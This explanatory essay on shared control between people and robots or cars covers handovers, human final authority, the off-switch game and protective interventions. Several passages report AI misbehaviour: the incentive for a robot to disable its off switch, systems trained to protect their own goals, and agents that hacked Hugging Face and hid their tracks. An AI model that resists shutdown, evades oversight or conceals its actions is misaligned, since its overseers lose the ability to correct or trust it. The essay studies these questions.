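# Robot control and shared autonomy: when a person may take control from a robot, and when a machine may take control from a person

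## How control passes between a person and a robot

People and software often share control of robots, cars and aircraft. Engineers and psychologists study how the two should divide the work, how control should pass between them, and who should prevail when they disagree. A handover is the passing of control in either direction. An override is taking control, or cancelling a command, without the other party's agreement. Final authority is the power to decide what happens in a disagreement.

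An assistive arm mounted on a wheelchair, such as the Kinova Jaco, lets a person with little use of their own arms fetch a cup or open a door. The arm may have seven degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), while the joystick that steers it has two or three. The user therefore usually presses a button to switch between modes, one in which the joystick moves the gripper through space and another in which it turns the gripper. In *Point and Go*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this scheme with eleven healthy people in their twenties, none with disabilities, who picked up a banana, poured cereal and opened a cabinet. On average, a trial took 111.9 seconds, with 11.1 mode switches and 52.7 pauses. When the researchers instead let users point the gripper and drive it in the direction it pointed, the averages fell to 76.8 seconds and 7.4 switches. These times are a poor guide to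 how fast a person with a spinal injury would work, but they give an idea of how much effort the controls alone require.

The software in that system only turns a push on the stick into a more useful movement. It doesn't estimate what the user is reaching for, so there is little room for conflict between the software and the user. There is more once the software infers which cup the user wants and steers towards it. This is called shared autonomy, in which the robot's own perception and planning help carry out what a person is trying to do. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, describe it for robot arms as a combination of the user's control signals with automated ones. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) lists several forms: assistance towards a goal, blending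 of inputs, filters on unsafe actions and automatic mode switching.

*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of the field, assigns intent and final authority to the person, and stabilisation, obstacle avoidance and fine motion to the software. These roles conflict when the user steers towards something the software treats as an obstacle. For example, a user may want to scratch a cheek with a robot arm's gripper when the software keeps the gripper away from faces. The user has final authority in that case only if the arm was built to let the user override the software.

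### Sharing control and trading it

A person and a machine share control when both are active at once, and trade control when they take turns. This distinction comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's work on undersea robots in the 1970s, and *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) takes it as a starting point. For example, a user and the software share control of a robot arm when the user's joystick and the software both move the gripper towards a cup. Arbitration is the rule that decides how much weight each command gets. The user and the software trade control when the user presses a button, the arm fetches the cup by itself, and the user then steers it the last few centimetres.

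One machine can offer both shared and traded control. The *CoNav Chair* (2025) is a powered wheelchair with manual, autonomous and shared modes. In shared mode, the driver and the software steer together. Control is traded when the chair switches from manual to autonomous mode and the software takes over from the driver. The shared mode was more usable than either of the others in a trial where 21 people without impairments drove the chair through a cramped indoor course.

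*Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) traces "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s and "shared autonomy" to a German space-robot experiment about twenty years later. It uses the terms interchangeably because the underlying ideas are similar and the methods overlap in practice. The distinction is still useful, because "shared control" refers to who is acting on the motion at a given moment, while "shared autonomy" refers to the purpose of the help, which a robot can give by taking turns with the person.

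Abbink and colleagues say that in shared control, the person and the robot should both be active, and each should also directly perceive how the other is influencing its action, without waiting to see where the machine goes. A motor in the joystick can let the user feel the software's input by hand. If the computer blends the two inputs internally, the user gets no such cue and has to work out why the arm went only half left after a push to the left. Abbink and colleagues also want the person to have the time and ability to influence the robot when the two conflict, so a wheelchair that chooses its own turns should announce each turn early enough for the user to overrule it.

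Abbink and colleagues recommend trading control when the person has ample time to return to the controls, since it frees them to attend to something else in the meantime, and sharing control when conditions can quickly leave the range the designers planned for. This advice is sensible but only partly tested. They concede that solid evidence that sharing solves the problems of trading is lacking, and they attribute this to how they and others have evaluated sharing, usually by comparing it with manual control. Two of them continued the debate with a colleague four years later in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), which grew out of ten years of classroom debates.

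Small studies are part of the problem. Hagenow and colleagues examined 195 papers from 2020 to 2024. The most common application was assistive robotics, with 49 papers. Fewer than two people took part in 41 of the studies, and those with more than two had a median of ten participants.

### Who starts a handover, and who ends up in control

*A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) classifies handovers between a driver and a car by who starts the change and who is in control after it. This gives four kinds of handover, and the scheme can also apply to other machines.

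- **The person takes control.** Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, built a search robot that could drive itself or run by teleoperation, meaning direct control by a person at a distance. An operator could take the controls from the software, for instance to drive closer to a hazard sign and read it.
- **The person gives control away.** In the kitchen robot of *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, the user picks a landmark with an eye tracker and the robot drives there alone.
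- **The machine gives control away.** Some systems in which one operator looks after several robots ask that operator for help when a task is failing. In a car the equivalent signal is a takeover request.
- **The machine takes control.** The software on Chiou and colleagues' robot could switch it to autonomous driving when the operator had left it standing to do another job.

Lu and de Winter distinguish taking control from receiving it mainly because whoever takes control has usually prepared to use it, while whoever receives it may not have. A driver who handles the handover badly can crash, which may be why most simulator experiments study takeover requests. This concern applies only partly to robots. A kitchen robot that has lost sight of the cup can generally wait until its user looks up, but a drone in a gust is more like a car in that it may not be able to wait.

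A machine can start a handover without overriding anyone. Lu and de Winter give the example of a future motorway convoy that cars may join only under automatic control. They recommend that automation act without consent only where a person would otherwise get hurt, such as when a driver has a heart attack at the wheel. A year later, in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) also distinguished between optional and mandatory handovers started by the driver. The same distinction applies to the arm, whose user may take over because they like to pour their own tea or because the arm is about to spill it.

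### Stopping, refusing, correcting and taking over

People arguing about who may "take control" often conflate four acts that require quite different amounts of power. If a robot arm is carrying a drink towards its user's mouth, stopping it means halting the motion and leaving the task undone. Refusing a command means not carrying out that one command, as when the software will not open the gripper in mid-air. Correcting means carrying out an altered version of the command, such as a slower movement or one that goes around a lamp. Taking over means that the other party now does the task and chooses the next movement as well.

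Either the person or the robot can intervene in any of these ways. For example, a person can press a stop button, decline a route the robot proposes, nudge its arm or take over the control stick.

The distinction between correcting and taking over matters most in practice, and researchers who study cars and robots draw it in much the same place. Lu and de Winter do not count it as a handover when a driver changes the set speed of a cruise control without turning it off. Chiou and colleagues do not count it as one when software blends its input with the operator's or blocks a collision, because the software acts within the current mode and the operator is still driving. Letting a robot correct its user while forbidding it to take over is therefore consistent. Corrections also differ, mainly in whether the person can overcome them with extra effort.

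Stopping a robot gives a person limited control, because the person may be unable to finish the task. If a user who cannot lift a cup stops the arm while it is holding one, the cup stays in the air. Factory robots rightly have emergency stops, but stopping is not always safe. An arm that freezes while tipping a cereal box goes on pouring. An arm that loses power while holding a heavy load may sag or drop it unless brakes hold the joints, and one that halts with somebody's hand trapped keeps it trapped. A car that avoids one danger by stopping in a motorway lane creates another, and so does a wheelchair that stops halfway across a road.

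Designers therefore need a fallback state, the safest condition the machine can reach by itself when nobody takes control. For a car, this may be stopping at the roadside. Lu and colleagues note that when neither the driver nor the automation is steering or braking, the car may attempt a pre-programmed action to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The arm's fallback depends on what it is holding. It can stand still if its gripper is empty, but if it is holding hot tea, it should lower the cup to a surface before letting go. Reaching a fallback state takes working sensors, working motors and some time, so the machine has to keep some control even when its fitness to control is in doubt. If it can't reach one, an unanswered takeover request could lead to a collision rather than just a delay.

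### What levels of automation leave out

The most common way to describe how a person and a machine divide a task is a scale of levels. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it acts unless the person stops it in time. At the highest level, it does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. Jenay Beer and colleagues adapted the idea to robots in 2014. Their ten levels run from manual work through teleoperation to full autonomy, based on which party does the sensing, planning and acting. Scales for cars are based on who steers, who controls the speed and who watches the road.

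Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, object to measuring autonomy on a single dimension. They reviewed 500 papers and found 235 that defined autonomy or implied a definition, 178 of which took it to mean the absence of a human operator. On such a scale, more human involvement means less robot involvement, but the two can increase together. A teleoperated robot and a swarm of drones both keep an operator busy, and the swarm does far more by itself. Lu and colleagues object that the scales for cars specify what the driver and the automation should be doing. Two people using the same car are therefore at the same level, even if only one is watching the road and ready to take the wheel.

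Fixing both faults would not settle who wins when the person and the machine disagree, and an experiment by Chiou and colleagues shows most clearly that this matters. Twelve volunteers guided a real robot through a set of offices to search for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. The robot had two levels of autonomy, teleoperation and autonomous navigation. In one condition, only the operator could switch between them. In another, the software could also switch when the robot's progress fell too far behind that of an expert planner, so these conditions differed only in who could change the level.

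When only the operators could switch control, they did so 9.1 times on average and finished the task in 328 seconds. When the software could also switch control, there were 15.1 switches and the task took 350 seconds, though the difference in time was not statistically significant. The software made only 3.4 of those switches, so the operators must have made nearly 12, more than they made when only they could switch.

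Chiou and colleagues call this a "conflict for control". An operator would leave the planned path to read a sign, or edge slowly through a gap that a box had narrowed. The software registered poor progress and switched to autonomy, and the operator switched back. A built-in pause of a couple of seconds after each switch did not prevent this. Trials in which the software switched more often also took longer, but that may be because it stepped in more for people who were already struggling. Letting both parties switch can work: in an earlier simulation with a more restricted task, the same arrangement improved performance and reduced the operators' workload. The conflicts arose when the operator had a reason for their actions that the software did not represent. If an operator is reversing out of a corner and software of this kind classifies the lack of progress as failure, a switch in the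 middle of the manoeuvre can cause a collision.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in medical care, proposes that developers report who has authority over a robot separately from what the robot can do. They would state who sets goals, approves high-risk actions, overrides the system and remains accountable.

There are four main views on who should have the authority to take control. Some people think a human should always have the last word. Others would let a machine overrule a person in certain cases, the easiest to justify being when a driver has a heart attack. A third, more pragmatic view is that control should go to whichever party will do better at that moment, which is roughly what Chiou and colleagues' software was designed to do. The fourth view comes from assistive robotics, where there is a case for letting the person who uses the robot decide how control is shared.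 Collier and colleagues found that more robot autonomy improved performance in this setting but weakened users' sense of causing and controlling what happens. People who hold these different views disagree about facts as well as values: whether people can take control back in time, how often machines are right when they intervene, what happens to people who work beside robots, and who is responsible after control has passed from one party to the other.

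## The view that a human should always have the last word

This view holds that a person should always have final authority over a machine, even when the machine is more likely to be right. It still allows a great deal of automation. A robot arm may plan its own route to a cup and slow down near the edge of a table, as long as its user can cancel either action. The view rules out hard protection, which is a machine intervention that the person cannot override while it lasts.

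### Human-centred automation

The best-known version of the view comes from aviation. By the late 1980s computers could fly an airliner for most of its route, and Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center wrote guidelines for dividing the work between computers and pilots. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) defines its approach as "automation designed to work cooperatively with human operators in pursuit of stated objectives". In a later book Billings described automation as one of many kinds of resources available to the operator. On this view, an autopilot is much like a checklist or a weather report, and the pilot decides when to use it.

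Billings's principles cover more than the operator's ability to switch the automation off. Sumwalt (2013), then a member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, listed them in slides for a workshop on automation. The operator must be involved in order to command effectively, and must be informed in order to be involved. The automation must behave predictably, and the operator must be able to monitor it. The automation must also monitor the operator so that it can detect mistakes. The operator must know what the automation is set to do, and the automation must have information about what the operator intends. If the operator tries to go outside the normal limits, the automation informs and cautions them.

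David Woods, who worked on cockpit automation with Billings and Nadine Sarter in the 1990s, studied what goes wrong without these conditions. The three wrote about "automation surprises", in which a cockpit system does something its pilots did not expect and cannot at first explain. The user of an assistive arm faces a similar surprise when the arm swings left for no visible reason but, unlike a pilot, can usually stop the machine and think.

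Microsoft has taken a similar position on its own AI models. On 14 September 2026 it published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which should guide the development of its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The draft requires the models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand, as BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports. Any breach of the code counts as a failure, so a model that evaded a stop command would fail even if it finished its task. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to train its models on the code afterwards.

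The draft concerns software, but its rule applies fairly directly to a robot arm. If the user says stop halfway through pouring, the arm should stop, even if that leaves the cup half full. An arm that goes to its fallback state by setting the cup down before it shuts off should still count as obeying.

### Unforeseen situations, responsibility and damage

Defenders of human authority often start by arguing that designers cannot anticipate everything. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council study of air traffic control, argues that neither automation nor its designers can foresee every possibility in a complex environment, so operators will need to use their own experience and judgement. For example, the programmer who made the arm keep its gripper away from faces was thinking about collisions and didn't consider that a user might want to scratch an itchy cheek. The argument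 is stronger for a robot in a home than for one in a fenced factory cell, where designers control most of what can happen. But it is a better reason to let people intervene than to always give them the last word, because operators also meet situations that are new to them, and a software limit may reflect accidents they have never heard of.

Another argument is based on responsibility. If a care worker has to answer for a patient's fall from a lifting robot, the care worker must be able to decide whether the robot lifts. Otherwise we would blame someone for a movement they could not prevent, while whoever could have prevented it had less reason to do so. This is persuasive, but it only shows that authority and responsibility should go together. A manufacturer could also meet that condition by accepting both.

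A simpler argument is that a machine that is wrong does less harm if somebody can stop it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, made this case for the draft code by pointing to July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and at times tried to cover their tracks. He called it "a warning shot". The argument does not require people to be wiser than machines, only that a mistaken stop does less harm than an error nobody can interrupt. A mistaken stop usually delays a wheelchair user by a few seconds, while an error the user cannot interrupt may send the wheelchair down a staircase. The argument is weaker in a motorway lane, where stopping is itself dangerous.

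### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple mathematical model to study how good a person's judgement has to be before it is worth asking for. They were responding to the worry that almost any goal gives a robot a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off. They asked what would give it a reason to leave the switch alone.

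The game has one robot, one person and one action the robot could take. The designers built the robot to do as much good for the person as it can, but it is unsure of the action's value to the person, U, which is negative if the action would do harm. The robot moves first and has three options.

1. It can act at once and bypass the person, which yields U.
2. It can switch itself off, which yields zero.
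3. It can announce the action and wait. The person then allows it, which yields U, or presses the off switch, which yields zero.

Suppose the person allows the action when it would help and blocks it when it would harm. Waiting then yields U if U is positive and zero if U is negative, so it never does worse than the other two options. It does strictly better whenever the robot sees some chance of help and some chance of harm, even if it is highly confident about which will happen. The robot loses nothing from the off switch, because the person presses it only when the action would do harm.

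The result depends on a link between the person's decision and the action's value, U. If the off switch were pressed at random, waiting would sometimes yield U and sometimes zero, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing whichever looked better, acting or switching itself off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly states the underlying assumption that the person knows the action's value and the robot does not.

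Suppose that the action is worth +50 with probability 0.8 and −50 with probability 0.2, and that the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 50 | −50 | 30 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless person | 50 | 0 | 40 |
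| Defer to a person who errs | 50(1 − *e*) | −50*e* | 40 − 50*e* |

Suppose a robot's action gains 50 with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses 50, so acting without deferring is worth 30 on average. Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 40, because the person prevents the loss. Deferring to a person with error rate *e* is worth 40 − 50*e*, which is more than 30 only if *e* is below 0.2, the robot's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, then, deferring is better only if the person is wrong less often than the robot. This standard rises as the robot improves. If the action were good with probability 0.95, the person's error rate would have to be below 0.05.

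This requirement is looser when the stakes are higher. If the bad outcome is worth −150 instead of −50, acting is worth only 10 and deferring is worth 40 − 70*e*, so deferring is better if the error rate *e* is below about 0.43. This illustrates the argument from damage, that even a rather unreliable person is worth asking when the robot's mistakes would be much worse than a lost opportunity.

The kind of error the person makes also matters. With the original stakes, an inattentive supervisor who approves everything yields 30, the same as the robot would achieve without asking. An overcautious supervisor who catches every bad action but also blocks half of the good ones yields only 20, so asking a person can make things worse.

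A constant error rate is a simplification, though *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) makes a similar one by giving the person a fixed probability of acting rationally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. They also assumed that the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is then

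Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the person's chance of allowing the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that chance rises as the action becomes more valuable. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is more useful when the robot is uncertain and the person responds to what is actually at stake. It is less useful when the robot has strong grounds for its guess and the person is likely to overrule it anyway.

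Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a person should not always have the last word, and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so they consider it irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. They add that this would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose judgement is not in question. This matters for assistive robots, because someone who moves the joystick slowly or unsteadily may know exactly what they want.

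### Letting the robot decide when to defer

The game shows when deferring is better, but a robot that works this out for itself has to use its own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that its actions are good 80 per cent of the time but its software estimates 95 per cent, and that the person errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 45 and deferring 42.5, so it acts. In fact acting is worth 30 and deferring 35, so the robot's overconfidence has led it to bypass the person when it should have deferred.

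This seems to me the best reason for "always" rather than "usually".

A fixed rule of deference leads to worse decisions when the person is the worse judge, but it does not rely on the machine to recognise its own mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, lists this reliance among the conditions of the off-switch result, in which deference degrades if the robot is overconfident or the person is irrational.

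Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots with different amounts of uncertainty and found that they produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt strengthened the incentive to wait but made the robots less useful, especially when they had more actions to choose from. A robot arm that asks for approval before each small finger movement is safe in a sense, but it may be too slow to help its user drink a cup of tea.

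Another difficulty is that the person and the robot may have different information. In the original game the person knows the action's value, but in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) each sees only part of the situation. The paper proves that the robot may then have an incentive to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, an arm may swerve because its camera has detected a child's hand that the user cannot see. The user sees only the swerve and sensibly presses stop, which leaves the arm in the child's way. The original paper points out that a robot may also lack a key fact and choose an action the person knows to be disastrous.

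Two further assumptions in the game favour deference. The first is that the person is the robot's only source of information about what the action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that, with other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. The second is that waiting carries no penalty. In the worked example, a delay that reduced the payoff by more than 10 would outweigh the benefit of consulting even a faultless person.

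Microsoft's plan avoids some of these problems because it would train deference into its models directly instead of making it depend on a calculation. It is uncertain whether such training would last. *The Veto Variable* describes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown during training could make deference stable and self-correcting. Others worry that training could produce systems that protect their own goals, and the paper finds no result that settles the question.

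### Asking the driver first

A Japanese experiment compared several ways of giving a person the last word. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, put 40 drivers aged 22 to 69 in a driving simulator. Each car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 60 km/h until it met a queue moving at 20 km/h. The other lane was still flowing. Every driver tried four designs, in an order that varied between drivers:

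- **Follow:** the car stayed behind the queue unless the driver took over.
- **Advise:** the car also suggested that the driver take over and overtake.
- **Approve:** the car offered to overtake and did so only if the driver pressed a button within six seconds.
- **Veto:** the car announced that it would overtake and did so unless the driver pressed a button within six seconds.

With the approve design, 36 of the 40 drivers pressed the button to let the car overtake. With the veto design, 15 pressed it to stop the car from overtaking. Nine of those 15 then took the wheel and overtook by hand, so they seem to have objected to the car's timing or driving rather than to overtaking itself.

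Muslim and colleagues report in their summary that drivers trusted and accepted the approve design more than the veto design, but their detailed results support this only weakly. The approve design scored "marginally higher" on every question, but the significant differences in trust were between the veto design and the two designs that never overtook on their own. Drivers who distrusted the veto design said six seconds was too little time to decide whether to cancel while faster cars were passing in the next lane.

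Drivers were also significantly more willing to use the follow and advise designs in real life than the other two. The researchers suggest this was because these designs spared drivers a critical decision about changing lanes. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the drivers' behavior, since 34 changed lanes by hand with the follow design and 37 with the advise design. They may have preferred to overtake manually.

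The eye-tracking results raise doubts about relying on human approval. Every driver who changed lanes by hand first checked the mirror for at least two seconds, but with the approve design, 11 drivers pressed the button without checking it. Approval did not ensure a safe gap either. The average time between the car and its neighbour in the other lane was 0.47 seconds, compared with 1.12 seconds with the follow design and a recommended three seconds. Nobody crashed, but a driver who approves without looking is like the supervisor in the off-switch game who lets everything through.

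Approval still has an advantage over a veto when the person is not paying attention. If the driver does nothing, the approve design leaves the car in the slow lane, while the veto design sends it into faster traffic. Four of the drivers fell asleep during automated driving. Similarly, a robot arm could ask before pouring or announce that it will pour unless told otherwise. Asking first should work better for the arm than for the car, since the arm can usually wait for an answer. However, an arm might ask dozens of times a day, and people may start to approve out of habit. An experiment with a few short drives in one day cannot show how quickly that would happen.

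### What a real last word requires

To use final authority well, a person needs to know what the machine is about to do and, where it matters, what it has detected. This is why Billings put so much weight on keeping operators informed. The person also needs time to understand the situation and respond. How much time people need is a matter for experiments, but the complaints about the six-second veto show that designers can offer a choice without leaving enough time to make it.

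The person also needs the skills for the particular decision. A wheelchair user can judge whether they want to enter a room without knowing how the chair's obstacle sensors work, but they may need training or a clear display to decide whether a sensor has failed. Finally, the person must be able to use the override. Someone who cannot leave their bed cannot reach an emergency stop on the far wall, and a remote operator cannot stop a robot over a broken connection.

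Critics object that formal authority without these things is empty, and the behaviour of the 11 drivers who approved an overtaking manoeuvre without checking the mirror suggests they are right. Such authority can even do harm, because a manufacturer may use the button's existence to blame the person who failed to press it. But this is mainly an objection to bad design. Designers can provide a better display if an operator lacks information, or make the machine slow down or ask earlier if the time is too short. Taking away the button would leave the operator just as badly informed and remove the one chance of catching an error.

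That reply fails when nobody can supply what is missing. A driver who has fainted has no information, time or skill to use, and insisting on that driver's final authority protects no one. The argument for machines that sometimes disobey or overrule people starts from cases like this. Defenders of the view could give the last word to another person, such as a remote operator, if one is available and quick enough. They could also say that the engineers who programmed the car to pull over had the last word, but then every machine intervention would count as a human decision, and the view would no longer rule anything out.

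## The view that a machine should sometimes overrule a person

A driver who has fainted, or who is reaching for something on the back seat, may be unable to use final authority in time. Some engineers conclude that a machine should sometimes act without a person's command, or against it. Few of them want machines to have final authority in general. They disagree with defenders of human authority about a limited set of cases, and much of their work is deciding which cases belong in that set.

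In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that a car should sometimes overrule its driver. Toshiyuki Inagaki studied driver assistance at the University of Tsukuba, and Sheridan co-wrote the ten-level scale of automation. They start from human-centred automation, the approach Billings defended, and say it needs an exception. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, in the version they cite, requires drivers to be able to perform every necessary manoeuvre at all times. But drivers get distracted and misjudge distances, and even those who understand a situation perfectly sometimes have too little time to react. Inagaki and Sheridan question whether software that has detected a driver braking late should do nothing just because nobody has told it to act.

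### Failing to act and acting wrongly

A driver can cause a crash by failing to act, such as when a distracted driver doesn't brake in time after the car ahead brakes hard, or by doing something unsafe, such as changing lanes just as a faster car comes up from behind. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, calls the first an omission-like error and the second a commission-like error. The user of a robot arm can make both kinds of error, by failing to stop the arm as it swings towards a lamp or by steering it into the lamp.

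Software that brakes for a distracted driver acts when the driver has given no command, whereas software that prevents a lane change overrides a command the driver is giving. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, saw no serious objection to letting a machine act for someone who cannot, but thought that letting it block what someone wants to do might be controversial.

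It can be hard to distinguish correcting a person's oversight from overruling their decision. A driver who does not brake may have missed the danger or may be about to steer around it. Software that monitors only the brake pedal cannot distinguish between these cases, and it overrules the driver's decision if it brakes when the driver was about to steer.

### What warnings and protection can prevent

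To prevent a crash when the driver is late in braking, the software must detect the danger, which it does with probability *d*, and recognise that the driver is not braking, which it does with probability *n*. If it then brakes by itself, the model treats the crash as avoided. If it only sounds a warning, the driver must also brake in time, with probability *w*. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors about the road and errors about the driver are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

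- Chance that a warning prevents the crash: *d* × *n* × *w*
- Chance that automatic braking prevents it: *d* × *n*

They give no figures, so suppose that the software detects danger with probability 0.95 and the driver's inaction with probability 0.99, and that drivers heed 70 per cent of warnings. Automatic braking then prevents 94 per cent of the crashes and a warning prevents 66 per cent. Whatever the figures, a warning cannot prevent more crashes than automatic braking, because *w*, the share of warnings that drivers heed, cannot be more than 1.

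For the lane change, the software first infers that the driver is about to change lanes, and then checks whether the lane is clear. Frequent glances at the side mirror are one clue. Inagaki describes an algorithm, developed from the behaviour of truck drivers, that could detect the intention a couple of seconds before the manoeuvre. If the lane is not clear, the software can sound a warning, apply soft protection or apply hard protection. Soft protection resists the driver, for example by making the steering wheel stiffer, but yields to extra effort. Hard protection ignores the steering wheel until the danger has passed.

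Suppose the software detects the intention with probability 0.9 and the danger with probability 0.95. Suppose also that 70 per cent of drivers give up the manoeuvre after a warning and 80 per cent when they feel the wheel stiffen.

| Response | Chance of preventing the crash | What happens if the lane was clear after all |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 60% | The driver hears a false alarm |
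| Soft protection | 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 68% | The driver has to push harder to change lanes |
| Hard protection | 0.9 × 0.95 = 86% | The driver cannot change lanes |

Hard protection prevents the most crashes because, like automatic braking, it needs no cooperation from the driver. The benefit of soft protection over a warning depends entirely on how drivers respond to the stiff wheel. If they push through it as readily as they ignore a warning, soft protection prevents no more crashes than a warning does.

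The software makes the same errors whichever response it uses, but their effect on the driver differs. If it wrongly infers that the driver intends to change lanes, a warning would annoy the driver, while a stiffer wheel would probably go unnoticed because the driver is not trying to turn it. Inagaki and Sheridan regard the chance that the software is wrong about both the driver and the lane as negligible if the errors are independent. The errors are less likely to be independent with a robot arm, because one camera may monitor both the user's hand and the obstacle, and a smear of soup on the lens could cause both errors at once.

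### How often the machine would be wrong

The chance of preventing a crash applies only to the rare moments when one is coming. Inagaki and Sheridan also include the probability, *f*, that the software classifies a safe road as dangerous, and they point out that a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. But they calculate the probabilities for safe and dangerous situations separately, and never combine them with how often those situations occur or how bad each outcome is. Both are needed to judge whether automatic braking is worth having.

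Suppose the software makes one false detection per 1,000 safe moments, and there are 10,000 safe moments for every dangerous one, counting only moments when the driver is not braking. Over those 10,000 safe moments, the software makes ten false detections and brakes wrongly 9.9 times on average. In the one dangerous moment, it brakes correctly with probability 0.94. It therefore brakes wrongly about ten times as often as it brakes correctly, although it classifies 99.9 per cent of safe moments and 95 per cent of dangerous ones correctly.

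This doesn't make the system a bad one, since a crash is usually much worse than an unnecessary stop. Let *N* be the number of safe moments for each dangerous one, *L* the harm done by a crash and *C* the harm done by a wrong braking. Automatic braking does more good than harm if

*d* × *L* > *N* × *f* × *C*.

The probability *n* cancels because it appears on both sides. With the figures above, a crash must be more than 10.5 times as bad as a wrong braking. This condition is easy to meet on an empty road, where a wrong braking only jolts and annoys the driver, but much harder to meet with a lorry close behind.

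Automatic braking also has to be better than a warning, which would have prevented some of the same crashes. If a false warning does harm *c*, automatic braking is the better choice if

*d* × (1 − *w*) × *L* > *N* × *f* × (*C* − *c*).

If there are ten false detections for every true one, a crash must be about 35 times as bad as the extra harm of a false braking over a false warning for automatic braking to be the better choice. But drivers who hear that many false warnings will probably start ignoring them, so false detections also weaken the case for warnings. If drivers heeded only 40 per cent of warnings, the ratio would fall to about 18.

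Timing also favours automatic braking. Inagaki and Sheridan note that software makes fewer false detections if it waits for more information. A warning cannot wait long, because the driver needs time to understand it and react. Automatic brakes can wait until almost the last moment, so assuming the same *f* for both is unfair. If waiting reduced false detections to one per 100,000 safe moments without missing more dangers, right brakings would outnumber wrong ones by nine or ten to one. Only records of real interventions can show which of these figures are realistic.

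The condition also applies to robots, though the numbers will differ. A powered wheelchair that brakes at the top of a staircase may also brake at a dark rug. Falling downstairs is so much worse than stopping at a rug that the wheelchair could make hundreds of false stops for each necessary one and still satisfy the inequality. However, its user might find that many false stops unbearable within a week. People tend to switch off safety functions they find unbearable, so *C* should include the risk that the user disables the braking and then falls.

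### What drivers accepted

*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared an audible warning, an automatic safety action and no help in a driving simulator with a moving base. Both kinds of help prevented accidents, but how well drivers accepted them depended on the situation. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) compared warnings with soft protection when drivers were short of time or information. Warnings sometimes failed to keep the driver safe, and soft protection worked less well when drivers reasoned incorrectly about an uncertain situation.

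In this research, drivers readily accepted a car that braked when they had failed to. They did not fully accept hard protection that blocked a lane change, even though it prevented accidents better than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture from this contrast that people will accept a machine that does what they could not or did not do, but may resist one that prohibits what they want to do.

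Drivers resisted hard protection even though the software in these experiments never misjudged the road or the driver. On a real road, where the software would sometimes intervene by mistake, they might resist hard protection more and like the automatic braking less.

Surprise may also explain the resistance. Inagaki and colleagues reported in 2007 that drivers accepted machine-initiated action as long as it could not cause an automation surprise. A car that ignores its steering wheel both frustrates and surprises its driver, so it is hard to know which of the two effects drivers minded. Designers need to know because a clear announcement might be enough to deal with surprise, but somebody who objects to being stopped needs a way to override the car.

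### Soft protection, slips and mistakes

Inagaki and Sheridan propose soft protection as an answer to drivers' resistance, because the machine can intervene on its own initiative but the driver can take authority back by pushing harder. They suggest that a similar arrangement could deal with automatic braking on a safe road. The drawback of this compromise, as Inagaki's 2008 paper concedes, is that a driver with a false belief can cancel a correct intervention.

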